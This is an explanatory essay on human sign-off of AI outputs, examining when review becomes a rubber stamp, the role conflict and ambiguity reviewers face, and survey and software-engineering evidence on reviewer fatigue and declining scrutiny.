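# Human sign-off on AI outputs and the risk of rubber-stamp review

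## What is a sign-off, and when is it a rubber stamp?

A sign-off is the approval that a person records before an AI system's output or proposed action takes effect. Hospitals, courts, banks and public offices now use large language models, the AI systems that generate text. Many organisations have a person check the output for errors before it takes effect, but that person's task is often vague. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on who answers for the output of language models, found that writers call for human oversight without stating which person reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

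In an invented case, a benefits officer works for a public agency that pays housing support. An AI system reads each claim file, works out whether the claimant qualifies, and drafts a decision letter with reasons. The officer sees the draft on her screen above a button marked "Approve". When she presses it, the letter goes out under her name and the payment starts, changes or stops. She receives eighty drafts in a seven-hour day, so she has a little over five minutes for each.

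### Three jobs that people call human review

In her ordinary work, the officer approves a finished output. The draft is complete, she can compare it with the file, and the claimant gets no letter until she acts.

Approving an agent's next action is different from reviewing a finished product. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email. Suppose the agency lets an agent gather the evidence for a claim, and halfway through it pauses for the officer's permission to request the claimant's bank records. This request is called a permission prompt. The officer has to judge one step in a chain of which she may have seen very little. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says that designers can set checkpoints in advance for particular actions, or the software that coordinates the agents can request a review during the run, for instance when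 costs pile up or behaviour looks unusual. It also says that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve each action of an agent on a long task. That seems too strong for short tasks, but the number of prompts grows quickly. If an agent took 200 steps per claim and each step needed approval, an officer handling eighty claims a day would face 16,000 prompts.

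The agency could also let the system decide routine claims on its own while the officer monitors it and can stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides this job into monitoring, such as reading system logs, and intervening, such as overwriting a wrong output or calling for technical support. Under this arrangement, the system sends letters without waiting for her approval, so they keep going out even when she isn't watching.

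Engineers say that a person who must approve each item is "in the loop" and that a person who watches and can step in is "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the word "oversight" for the person on the loop, who is prepared and placed to intervene but is not a necessary link in every decision. By that definition, an officer who approves drafts all day is not an overseer in that role, however carefully she reads. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any supervision of a system by a person who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects, and includes the reversal of faulty decisions. The broad definition is more useful for thinking about rubber stamps, because a person can do any of these jobs without really checking anything. The distinction between the roles still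 matters for measurement, because a monitor signs nothing. She therefore has no approval rate (the share of items presented that a reviewer approves), and her neglect leaves even less evidence than a careless approval does.

### Nominal approval and substantive review

Nominal approval, or rubber-stamping, is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal. Substantive review is examination by someone who has the time, evidence, skill and authority to refuse, and who uses them. (What the law counts as meaningful review is a separate matter.)

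The "could" in the definition of nominal approval means that even a diligent reviewer's sign-off can be nominal. The officer may read every line of a draft and still give nominal approval if her screen offers no way to refuse, or if a refused draft goes out the next morning anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give the examples of a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default.

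An examination can also catch some faults and miss others. If the officer reads the letter but never opens the file, she could catch a misspelt name or a sum that does not add up, but not an income figure that the system took from the wrong payslip. Her approval is then a real check on the spelling but only a nominal one on the income. Most actual sign-offs probably fall somewhere between real and nominal, and Sterz and colleagues likewise treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree.

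To do better, the officer would first need more time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that build, defend and test software, sets a usable standard, which is that the window for the decision must be longer than a competent reviewer needs. If a proper check of a claim takes fifteen minutes, the officer can do 28 in her day, and the other 52 drafts won't be properly checked.

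She also needs evidence when she decides: the claim file, the origin of each figure, and some indication of how uncertain the system was. A well-written draft is a poor substitute. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning a weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows the doubts. A letter that states a claimant's income to the penny looks the same whether the system found the figure on a payslip or guessed it from a bank transfer.

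*Builder, Defender, Breaker* has a demanding test for competence. The reviewer must be able to do the task unaided and must keep in practice by sometimes doing so. An officer who joined the agency after the AI system arrived, and who has never decided a claim unaided, may fail this test through no fault of her own.

The authority to intervene is easily confused with a means of changing the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the two separately and describes approval as largely formal where such conditions are absent. For example, the staff manual may entitle the officer to refuse any draft while the software has no place for her to record a refusal.

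The last condition is freedom to refuse without penalty. Extra paperwork can be a penalty, even without a reprimand. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may accept its output if they expect to have no good explanation to put in the report. This is plausible for the officer, who writes nothing when she approves and would fall behind her colleagues if she had to write a page of justification for every refusal.

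Sterz and colleagues organise much the same material more abstractly. In their account, an effective overseer has causal power (she can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and the remedy), self-control (she can choose a course and follow it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). Their example of a threat to self-control is a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. If so, an officer who lacks one of them is not morally responsible for the error above her signature, although the letter suggests that she is. They warn against carrying this over into law.

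None of these lists comes from an experiment that added and removed the conditions one at a time. Sterz and colleagues synthesise research from psychology, law, philosophy and computing, and Kasneci and Kasneci describe their article as a perspective piece that doesn't estimate how common the failures are. The lists give good reason to expect a review to fail when a condition is missing, but we can't tell from them how often that happens.

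### Why agreement proves little

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be doing her job perfectly. Suppose 10 of 200 drafts contain an error. If she examines every draft and makes no mistakes, she will approve 190, an approval rate of 95%. Her catch rate, the share of faulty drafts she stops, will be 100%. A colleague who examines nothing and rejects 10 drafts at random will also have an approval rate of 95%, but his catch rate will average 5%.

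His refusals also do harm, because nearly all the decisions he refuses were correct. Sterz and colleagues list overriding accurate or fair outputs as a known failure of human oversight, and they mention people who overwrite outputs to feel needed. So a low approval rate doesn't show that the review is substantive either.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This test is fair only over a long run. If each draft has an independent 5% chance of error, a batch of 20 has about a 36% chance of containing no errors, so a reviewer who approves the whole batch may have done nothing wrong. For a batch of 200, that chance is less than 1 in 25,000. The test also requires an error rate measured independently of the reviewer's own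 overrides. A recorded click doesn't show whether the reviewer spent fifteen minutes reading or half a second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document their reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and that auditors check a sample of the agreements.

Reviewers can wrongly agree with a system because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other available evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely with systems that work reliably, because people then have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere.

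### The developer, the employer and the reviewer

Whether the officer has what she needs depends mostly on two organisations, the developer that builds the AI system and the employer she works for. EU law calls the developer the "provider", and calls the employer the "deployer" if it uses the system. Chaturvedi and colleagues make the provider responsible for the model itself, for training it to behave acceptably and for the decision to release it. In their account, deployers set policy, allocate roles and place the system in a workflow. They also describe integrators, firms between the two that add the interface, the instructions to the model and the connections to databases and other tools. A single company may do the work of both provider and integrator, and the difference matters little to the officer.

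An officer's employer usually controls the number of drafts in her queue, her training, her targets, and what happens to her when she refuses to sign off. The product's builders control what the screen shows, whether it has a button for refusal, and which of an agent's actions trigger a permission prompt. An agency can usually configure some of this, and a large one can negotiate for more. The officer controls her own attention and judgement, within the limits set by her employer and the builders. Even her knowledge of the system can go out of date, because providers update models and their instructions after release and deployers change the documents that a system draws on.

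Small design choices in a product can change the reviewer's job. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants who had overseen an AI system that graded student work redesigned its interface. They removed the "accept" button for individual tests to separate their own task from the system's grading.

### Role theory

Psychologists' standard vocabulary for describing people caught between expectations goes back to *Organizational stress* (Kahn and colleagues, 1964). In it, a role is what other people expect of whoever holds a position, and a role sender is anyone whose expectations help define that role. The officer's role senders include her team leader, the agency's auditors, her colleagues, the claimants and arguably the developer, who also gives her instructions on screen.

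Role conflict arises when she cannot meet all the expectations at once. *An overview of role stress theory and recent research advances* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four forms that Kahn and colleagues distinguished.

- Intrasender conflict comes from a single sender. The team leader tells the officer to read every file in full and also to clear all eighty drafts by closing time.
- In intersender conflict, different senders want incompatible things. The team leader wants the backlog gone this week, and the auditor wants a written reason for every approval.
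- Inter-role conflict sets two of a person's roles against each other. On Thursdays the officer advises claimants on how to appeal, and some of them have come about letters that she signed.
- Person-role conflict is a clash between the role and the person's own values (or, in Bian and colleagues' definition, abilities). A draft refuses a man whose form arrived late because he was in hospital. The rules require the refusal, the draft is correct, and she thinks it is wrong to send it.

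Sterz and colleagues give an example of inter-role conflict that is closer to real AI deployments. A manager is responsible both for overseeing the fairness of a hiring system and for inviting only the best candidates to interview. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting extra people who look weaker on paper, she cannot fulfill both duties.

Role ambiguity is a lack of clear information about duties, authority or the standard of good work. Nobody has told the officer whether "Approve" means that she has verified the facts or only that she saw nothing odd, or whether she may overrule the system on a question of judgement. *Role Stress*, a guide from QIC-WD, an American centre on the child-welfare workforce, distinguishes ambiguity, which is too little information, from role conflict, which is too much contradictory information. Bian and colleagues cite the view that ambiguity depends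 on how people perceive what they have been told, which varies with experience and with how well the organisation communicates. The officer's role can therefore be ambiguous even if there is a clear policy in a manual she has never opened.

Role overload means being expected to do more work than the available time or capacity allows. Eighty files at fifteen minutes each take twenty hours, and the officer has seven, so her overload is quantitative. Overload is qualitative when the work is too difficult, as when a draft depends on the treatment of a foreign pension and she has never learned those rules. Writers disagree about whether overload is separate from role conflict. Bian and colleagues report that researchers had added it by the 1980s as a third dimension beside conflict and ambiguity, while *The Moderating Effect of Organizational Identification* counts it as a fifth kind of role conflict.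 The team leader's demands show why the two are hard to separate, since "read everything" and "finish by five" conflict only because the day is short.

People can also overload themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, some participants graded every student submission by hand instead of overseeing the AI grader. They did this partly from a sense of responsibility, even though they recognised it was inefficient. The paper classes this as overload and, more tentatively, as role conflict, because their own standard clashed with the job they had been given.

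Strain is the person's response to all this, such as fatigue, anxiety, withdrawal or the wish to quit. The officer, an invented example, sleeps badly before the end-of-month backlog and has started to look at other jobs. The link between such conditions and strain is well documented in ordinary work. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, found that role ambiguity and role conflict are associated with tension and dissatisfaction, but only weakly with other people's ratings of performance.

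## Which demands on a reviewer conflict, and which are unclear?

The benefits officer is invented, but people in hospitals and banks describe pressures much like hers. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) draws on conversations with 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers, 25 in individual interviews and 15 in focus groups, at one English NHS trust, an organisation that runs public hospitals. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme. The paper gives two incompatible breakdowns of the sample, one with 20 clinicians and the other with 28, so its counts are rough. The researchers warn that junior staff may have held back criticism in focus groups that included their seniors.

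Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs in which an AI system scheduled work, allocated resources or recommended choices. They sort the systems by who holds authority. An "assistant" makes suggestions and the worker decides. An "arbiter" decides and the worker explains the decision to someone else. A "manager" produces the default course of action, and a worker who departs from it has to justify doing so.

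Only the doctors clearly had sign-off. The bank staff had almost no power to refuse, so their interviews help show what remains of a reviewer's job when approval is a formality. All the doctors used AI assistants and all the bank staff faced AI arbiters, so we can't tell whether their complaints come from the AI's role or from the industry. The interviews are also at least two years old, since the researchers published other material from the same sessions in 2024.

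### Demands that pull against each other

The demand for speed can conflict with the demand for scrutiny. Participants in the NHS study praised AI for shortening the turnaround of routine tests. One administrator said that the trust labelled AI findings clearly so that staff could act quickly, but that clinicians stayed cautious when a finding came without a rationale. A biomedical scientist described a case in which CellaVision, software that helps laboratories classify blood cells, flagged an odd pattern in a patient's red cells that suggested a rare anaemia. The software gave no reason, and the laboratory had to investigate by hand. Staff still didn't know how far to trust the software.

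That investigation uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save. In *Between automation and alienation* (2026), Can and Nawabi argue that AI can shift radiologists' work into constant verification while their departments turn the expected savings into higher targets. Their paper is an opinion piece with no data of its own, but the benefits agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the officer used to take 30 minutes to assess a claim and write the letter, and finished 14 a day. If the AI system drafts the letter and she takes 15 minutes to check it, she can finish 28. If the agency sets a target of 80, it has accounted for the writing time she saves but not for most of the checking time she still needs.

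Time pressure can also remove a reviewer's power to act. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a person who has only seconds to understand a warning from one whose override option disappears before she can use it. More knowledge would help the first person but not the second.

**Using the AI to decide while also overseeing it.** Sterz and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct the system's unfairness. They worry that her duties as a recruiter may give her intentions that don't suit an overseer. She might stop looking for unfairness because finding it would make recruiting harder.

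Reviewers also face a practical conflict over when to look at the AI's output. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending may pay more attention to facts that fit the prediction. This is anchoring, the pull of an initial figure on later judgement. A reviewer who uses AI to save effort has good reason to read its recommendation first, but as an overseer she also has good reason to form her own view beforehand, and she can't do both on the same case.

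Lee and colleagues interviewed a recruiting director who said that his decision-support software's recommendation became his team's starting point, and that they usually followed it unless someone had a very strong reason to object. Doctors in the same study also used AI in their own decisions, but a radiologist said it stayed in the background while humans made the final call. Using the AI's advice while also checking it may therefore cause less trouble in a profession that already treats disagreement with the machine as a normal part of the work. This is only a tentative conclusion because the study included so few people from each field.

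**A reviewer can be held responsible for a result without controlling it.** A doctor in the NHS study, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for bad AI advice would fall on the developers. A junior doctor who used AI to read chest X-rays worried about recommendations for further invasive tests, because patients might blame the doctor rather than the system if the software turned out to be wrong.

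Lee and colleagues call this pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry": workers remain answerable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to an AI system. Two bank branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers believed from experience that the automated decision had missed something important, but the software gave them few ways to record the circumstances or change the outcome.

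Can and Nawabi write that radiologists may be accountable for outcomes while having little influence over the pace of their work, the standards used to judge them, or how their department introduces AI. The employer sets some of these constraints and the AI developer sets others, and the two may not agree.

Role conflict, as Kahn and colleagues used the term, requires incompatible expectations, so lack of control alone does not qualify. It becomes a role conflict when customers expect a branch manager to correct an unfair decision and the bank expects the decision to stand.

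**Explaining a decision that the system made.** A banker told Lee and colleagues that customers who were refused a loan asked her why, never the software, because she was the person sitting in front of them. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He had no explanation and could only apologise.

The customers wanted a reason and some idea of what to do next, but the bank had given its staff little more than the decision itself. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record". The banker wanted to know which changes to an application would turn a refusal into an approval, so explaining how the software worked internally might not have helped her much. Similarly, one of the NHS doctors asked how to explain an alert to a patient when they couldn't see the logic behind it.

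A reviewer with real power to refuse can also end up having to explain a choice she never checked. Suppose a claimant calls a benefits officer about a letter she approved after five minutes. Her signature suggests that she knows why the agency used a particular income figure. If she admits that the system chose the figure and she never checked it, she reveals that her approval of it was nominal. She might be tempted to make up a plausible reason instead.

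### What reviewers are left to guess

**What counts as an adequate check.** Half of the NHS participants said that people must review AI recommendations, but "review" covered different activities. A nurse wanted to test each serious alert against her own clinical judgement. Administrators described protocols for manual review, particularly of unexpected outputs. A biomedical scientist said that staff began to double-check everything after discovering that the AI was under-reading certain cell abnormalities in minority patients. Presumably a lighter check had seemed adequate before then. Reviewers need to know where a system tends to fail in order to judge how closely to check its outputs.

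The radiologist in Lee and colleagues' study wanted the software to flag scans whose quality limited its performance, for instance because of slice thickness or angle. He also complained that experts and trainees saw the same display. An expert may need only a quick signal to confirm or challenge a judgement, while a trainee needs to see enough reasoning to learn how to make one, so a single definition of an adequate check would probably not suit both.

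Clearer instructions could also turn an ambiguity into an open conflict. If the benefits agency wrote down that an adequate check takes fifteen minutes, everyone could see that the officer's daily target was impossible. While the manual only tells the officer to "review" each draft, her team leader can keep the target, and the officer has to decide which parts of the check to drop.

**When to override.** Even a reviewer who has examined the evidence needs to know how much doubt justifies a refusal. The answer depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is wrong, *A* the cost of approving a wrong draft and *R* the cost of refusing a correct one. Refusal is the better choice when

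*pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If a wrong benefits letter does nine times as much harm as a needless refusal, the officer should refuse any draft that she thinks has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, she should refuse only above 50%. Two careful officers could read the same file, agree on the probability of error and still make opposite decisions, because nobody has told them how their employer weighs the two mistakes. The recruiting director's "very strong reason" sounds like a high threshold, but a new member of his team would have to learn by trial and error what qualifies.

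**Who is to blame.** Of the 40 NHS participants, 28 thought that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 thought that developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both views. The two views are compatible, but they leave a doctor's share of the blame unclear. One developer could not say whether the user or the algorithm would be at fault if a triage system ranked a patient's urgency wrongly, and wanted an agreed protocol for flagging such incidents.

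Clinicians also worried that the trust's procedure for investigating serious incidents did not include the AI systems' audit logs. If so, investigators might judge a doctor's decision without seeing what the software showed her. Can and Nawabi classify unclear accountability for AI errors as role ambiguity, and suggest that it can lead to defensive practice, in which doctors try to protect themselves from blame.

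A reviewer may not know whether an override will be welcome. An NHS administrator told Nouis and colleagues that staff logged every AI recommendation and whether clinicians followed it. When errors were consistent, administrators investigated both the algorithm and the users. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a clinician who knows only that staff log her overrides can't tell whether the record will be treated as evidence of care or of disobedience.

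The recruiting director had less doubt. Anyone on his team who disagreed with the AI had to explain why, and choosing something else felt like "the decision that needs defending". His account fits Sterz and colleagues' hypothesis that having to justify an override discourages people from making one, but one man's experience can't confirm it.

Sometimes an employer has good reason to discourage overrides. A supply chain analyst in the same study complained that people who ignored the AI's output disrupted the work of everyone who depended on it. A crew member at a multinational chain said that when someone came to check whether staff were following the AI's schedule, the staff complied for a while and then went back to what they preferred. A reviewer is probably in the most confusing position when her written instructions tell her to use her judgement but her colleagues treat each refusal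 as a disruption.

### What research on other jobs suggests

Psychologists have measured role conflict and ambiguity in ordinary jobs for decades, mostly with a questionnaire that Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published in 1970. According to QIC-WD, six of the questionnaire's 14 statements measure ambiguity, such as "I know what my responsibilities are", and eight measure conflict, such as "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people". Researchers combine the answers into separate scores for conflict and ambiguity. Jackson and Schuler report that about 85% of studies used these scales.

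They judged the scales satisfactory, though they noted that other researchers had questioned the wording. Agreeing with the sample statement on ambiguity indicates that a job is clear, while agreeing with the one on conflict indicates that it has conflicts. If the other items follow this pattern, a person who tends to agree with any statement will appear to have a clear job full of conflicts. The items are also very general. The benefits officer could truthfully say she knows her responsibilities, because she knows she has to approve letters, and still not know what an adequate check is.

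Jackson and Schuler's meta-analysis statistically pooled results from 96 articles. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The table gives the average correlation they found and, in brackets, their estimate after correcting for imperfect measurement and the limited range of scores in the samples.

| Outcome | Role ambiguity | Role conflict |
|---|---|---|
| General job satisfaction | −0.30 (−0.46) | −0.31 (−0.48) |
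| Tension or anxiety | 0.30 (0.47) | 0.28 (0.43) |
| Inclination to leave | 0.18 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.34) |
| Performance, rated by the worker | −0.24 (−0.37) | −0.02 (−0.03) |
| Performance, rated by others | −0.08 (−0.12) | −0.07 (−0.11) |
| Performance, measured objectively | −0.08 (−0.10) | 0.01 (0.02) |

An observed correlation of 0.30 with how people feel about their work is a modest but real link, accounting for about 9% of the variation. The link with objectively measured performance is close to zero, though that result rests on only nine samples for ambiguity and three for conflict. People with unclear jobs rate their own work lower, but other people's ratings of it barely differ. They may be underrating themselves, or they may notice something the other measures don't capture.

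People who got less feedback from others tended to find their jobs less clear. The correlation between feedback and ambiguity was −0.35, or −0.58 after correction, one of the strongest found for ambiguity. This could matter a good deal for sign-off, because a reviewer who approves a faulty item may never hear about it.

The much larger meta-analysis that Gargi Sawhney and colleagues published in the *Journal of Vocational Behavior* in 2026 pools 515 studies and includes role overload, which Jackson and Schuler left out. The researchers summarise it in *El estrés laboral no siempre se debe a la carga de trabajo* (Harvard Business Review, 2026). Ambiguity was the most harmful of the three stressors for job satisfaction, perceived fairness, task performance and voluntary help beyond the job description. Conflict was the worst for burnout, psychological distress, counterproductive behaviour such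 as slacking, and the intention to quit. Overload had its closest links with negative emotions and physical symptoms. A hospital that is losing its reviewers might therefore do better to look for conflicting demands, even though it is fair to call ambiguity the most harmful stressor across many outcomes.

Press reports give different totals for the number of people in those studies. People Matters' *Journal of vocational behaviour report* gives nearly 80,000, in 558 samples. Dagens PS's *515 studier under 60 år* gives nearly 790,000, and HCAMag's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor* gives nearly 800,000. A total near 800,000 is more likely, since 80,000 looks like the same number with a zero missing. That would be about 1,400 people per sample, so a few very large surveys may dominate the averages if the researchers weighted studies by size, as meta-analysts usually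 do.

HCAMag reports that ambiguity is responsible for 80.7% of the decline in task performance and 69.7% of the drop in work engagement, but according to Dagens PS, these are shares of what the three stressors explain together. If all three explained 10% of the differences in performance, ambiguity would account for about 8 percentage points. Neither outlet gives the combined total, so the percentages rank the stressors but don't show how strong any of their effects are.

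Dagens PS also reports that conflict was unrelated to performance and that overload was associated with higher engagement. An employer who watches only output and enthusiasm could therefore miss both problems.

One reason to be careful about applying any of this to AI reviewers is that most of the studies Jackson and Schuler pooled measured everything at one point in time, so they can't show what caused what. Ambiguity may make people anxious, but anxious people may also find the same instructions less clear, and a bad manager could cause both. Sawhney and colleagues give a similar warning about causation, which HR Dive leaves out when it states that ambiguity "caused" the most stress.

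The averages also hide large differences between workplaces. In Jackson and Schuler's data, statistical artefacts such as small samples and imperfect measurement left 73% of the variation in the correlations between ambiguity and job satisfaction unexplained. They take a remainder this large as a sign that other factors alter the relationship. Ambiguity might do unusual damage when the job is reviewing AI output, or it might matter little, and we can't tell which from an average over all jobs.

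Measures of a reviewer's performance ought to include the share of errors she catches. A team leader who sees only the length of the queue may give the best rating to an officer who approves eighty drafts without opening a file. A study that relied on such ratings could find that unclear instructions don't harm performance, even if they let many more errors through.

The interview studies have the opposite weakness. They involve people who work with AI, but neither Nouis and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues gave them the role questionnaire or measured how many faults they caught. Describing the interviewees' complaints as role conflict and ambiguity is an inference from the definitions. A direct test would be to give the questionnaire to people who sign off AI outputs and plant known errors among the real items, to see whether reviewers with less clear roles miss more of them. The test would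 be more convincing if the employer also gave a random half of the reviewers a precise standard for checking and gave the others the usual instructions.

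## What does reviewing AI output do to the people who do it?

The benefits officer works seven hours a day, which gives her 8.4 minutes per case if her agency sends her 50 cases and about 50 seconds if it sends her 500. Either way, she has time for only 28 proper checks, at 15 minutes each. Suppose one draft in twenty contains an error, and she checks 28 files at random, catches every error in them, and approves the rest unread. On average she will stop 1.4 faulty letters a day, which is 56% of the faulty letters if she has 50 cases and less than 6% if she has 500.

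A reviewer with a long queue may read faster or stay late to keep up, which can exhaust her. Other pressures don't depend on the queue. Being answerable for the letters she reviews can make her tense even on a day with only five cases. If the AI system has taken over the part of the job she enjoyed, shortening the queue won't restore it. An employer would need different remedies for these problems, but researchers have mostly measured them together.

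### A company where the queue doubled

The best records of what happens when AI multiplies the work to review come from software. Programmers submit code changes as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges them into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

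The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more developers, so its total volume grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer about doubled.

The reviewers didn't examine twice as much. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. This looks a lot like the case of the officer who can check 28 files however long her queue is, though reviewers may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

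Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code without checking it. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-created with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-created ones were no less likely to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Scrutiny declined across the company's code as a whole, which suggests that the cause was the volume of work rather than a special trust in AI.

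Despite all this, the usual signs of trouble barely changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-created change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

The lost human review may never have caught much that would later need undoing, or the automated reviewers may now have caught it instead. But quality could also have fallen without changing these numbers. The company may have used AI for safer changes. The revert rate also falls if reverts increase more slowly than pull requests. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, and all pull requests were 1.8 times theirs. If a team had previously made 1,000 changes and 20 reverts, it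 would now make 1,800 changes and 28 reverts, so its revert rate would fall from 2% to about 1.6% even though its customers saw more failures. Faults may also take longer to notice, and therefore to undo, when fewer people read the code.

The merge rate is even harder to interpret. Careless approval pushes it up and a larger number of bad proposals pushes it down, so it could stay steady while both increase. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. That seems right, because if human review had been catching a lot of obviously broken code, reverts would probably have jumped, but slower damage could easily have gone unnoticed.

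The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and a public target, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and finds that throughout the period, another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code did fall.

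Skipping review altogether seems unusual in open-source projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median project merged almost nothing without review in any month, whether a person or an agent had written it. Agents' pull requests also merged faster than people's, the reverse of what He and colleagues found. He and colleagues held the author and the size of the change constant, and this difference in method could explain the opposite results.

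None of these researchers asked the reviewers how they felt. The closest evidence from He and colleagues is on working time. After developers adopted AI tools, the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes, and the company-wide share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Those figures overstate any change in hours, because each extra pull request adds another timestamp. They also cover everything developers did, including writing code.

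### Fatigue

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports the most widely covered survey on the mental effects of supervising AI. Researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers. They use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it at some point.

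Oversight was measured by workers' own reports of how much direct monitoring their AI work required, according to Search Engine Journal. Those with a high degree of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with a low degree, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. These appear to be differences in average scores. If the low-oversight group had averaged 3.0 on a five-point fatigue scale, a 12% increase would put the high-oversight group at 3.36, a noticeable but moderate difference.

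People who said they had experienced brain fry scored 33% higher on decision fatigue than people who said they hadn't. They also reported minor errors, such as formatting mistakes, 11% more often and major errors, those with serious consequences, 39% more often, according to HRD's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that 34% of them intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

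The estimate of that last gap is imprecise. Even if all 1,488 people used AI, only about 208 reported brain fry. If they are treated as a simple random sample, the difference of 9 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The rates for separate occupations, such as 26% in marketing and 18% in software development, must be based on even smaller groups.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem for anyone interested in sign-off. It covered using AI, interacting with it and overseeing it, so a person could answer yes without ever having approved anything. The finance director quoted by several outlets had spent the day going back and forth with an AI tool to organise their own ideas. In CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, a consultant described the strain of waiting five seconds for one task and five minutes for another, with several windows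 open. Switching between tasks like this is tiring, but it differs from checking a finished draft. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) similarly distinguishes the burden of assuring the quality of AI output in software engineering from the mental effort of processing it, though an engineer who keeps rewriting a prompt until the answer is good enough does both.

Like most of the older studies of role stress, the survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show what caused what. Demanding jobs, for instance, may involve both more AI use and more exhaustion. The survey also relied on self-reported errors, and people can only report the errors they know about. An officer who approves 500 letters without opening a file might truthfully report little effort, little fatigue and no mistakes.

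BCG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on how to introduce AI. Its researchers recommend redesigning jobs and supporting managers, which are services that consultancies sell. But BCG also promotes AI adoption, which gives it some reason to play down the harm. Its commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the causal language, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, BCG's notice about the article, says that brain fry "can increase employee errors", but the survey shows only that the two are correlated.

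Some support comes from radiology, where researchers have used established measures of burnout. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, describes a national survey of 6,726 radiologists in China. In the survey, 40.9% of the AI group and 38.6% of the others had burnout, and the association was stronger with more frequent use. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024), which reports the survey, found that among radiologists under 40, regular AI users had 1.23 times the comparison group's odds of burnout and consistent users had 1.53 times. High workload added to the risk. But this too was a survey at one point in time, the overall gap is small, and radiologists who use AI to read scans may do a lot of checking or very little.

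Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, suggest that clinicians have a "verification budget", a limit on the mental effort they are willing to put into checking a machine's work. They studied what people in seven healthcare forums on Reddit wrote in 2024 and 2025 about AI tools that write clinical notes. From 2,645 pieces of text, they kept 39 incidents, all from five threads, and coded them by theme.

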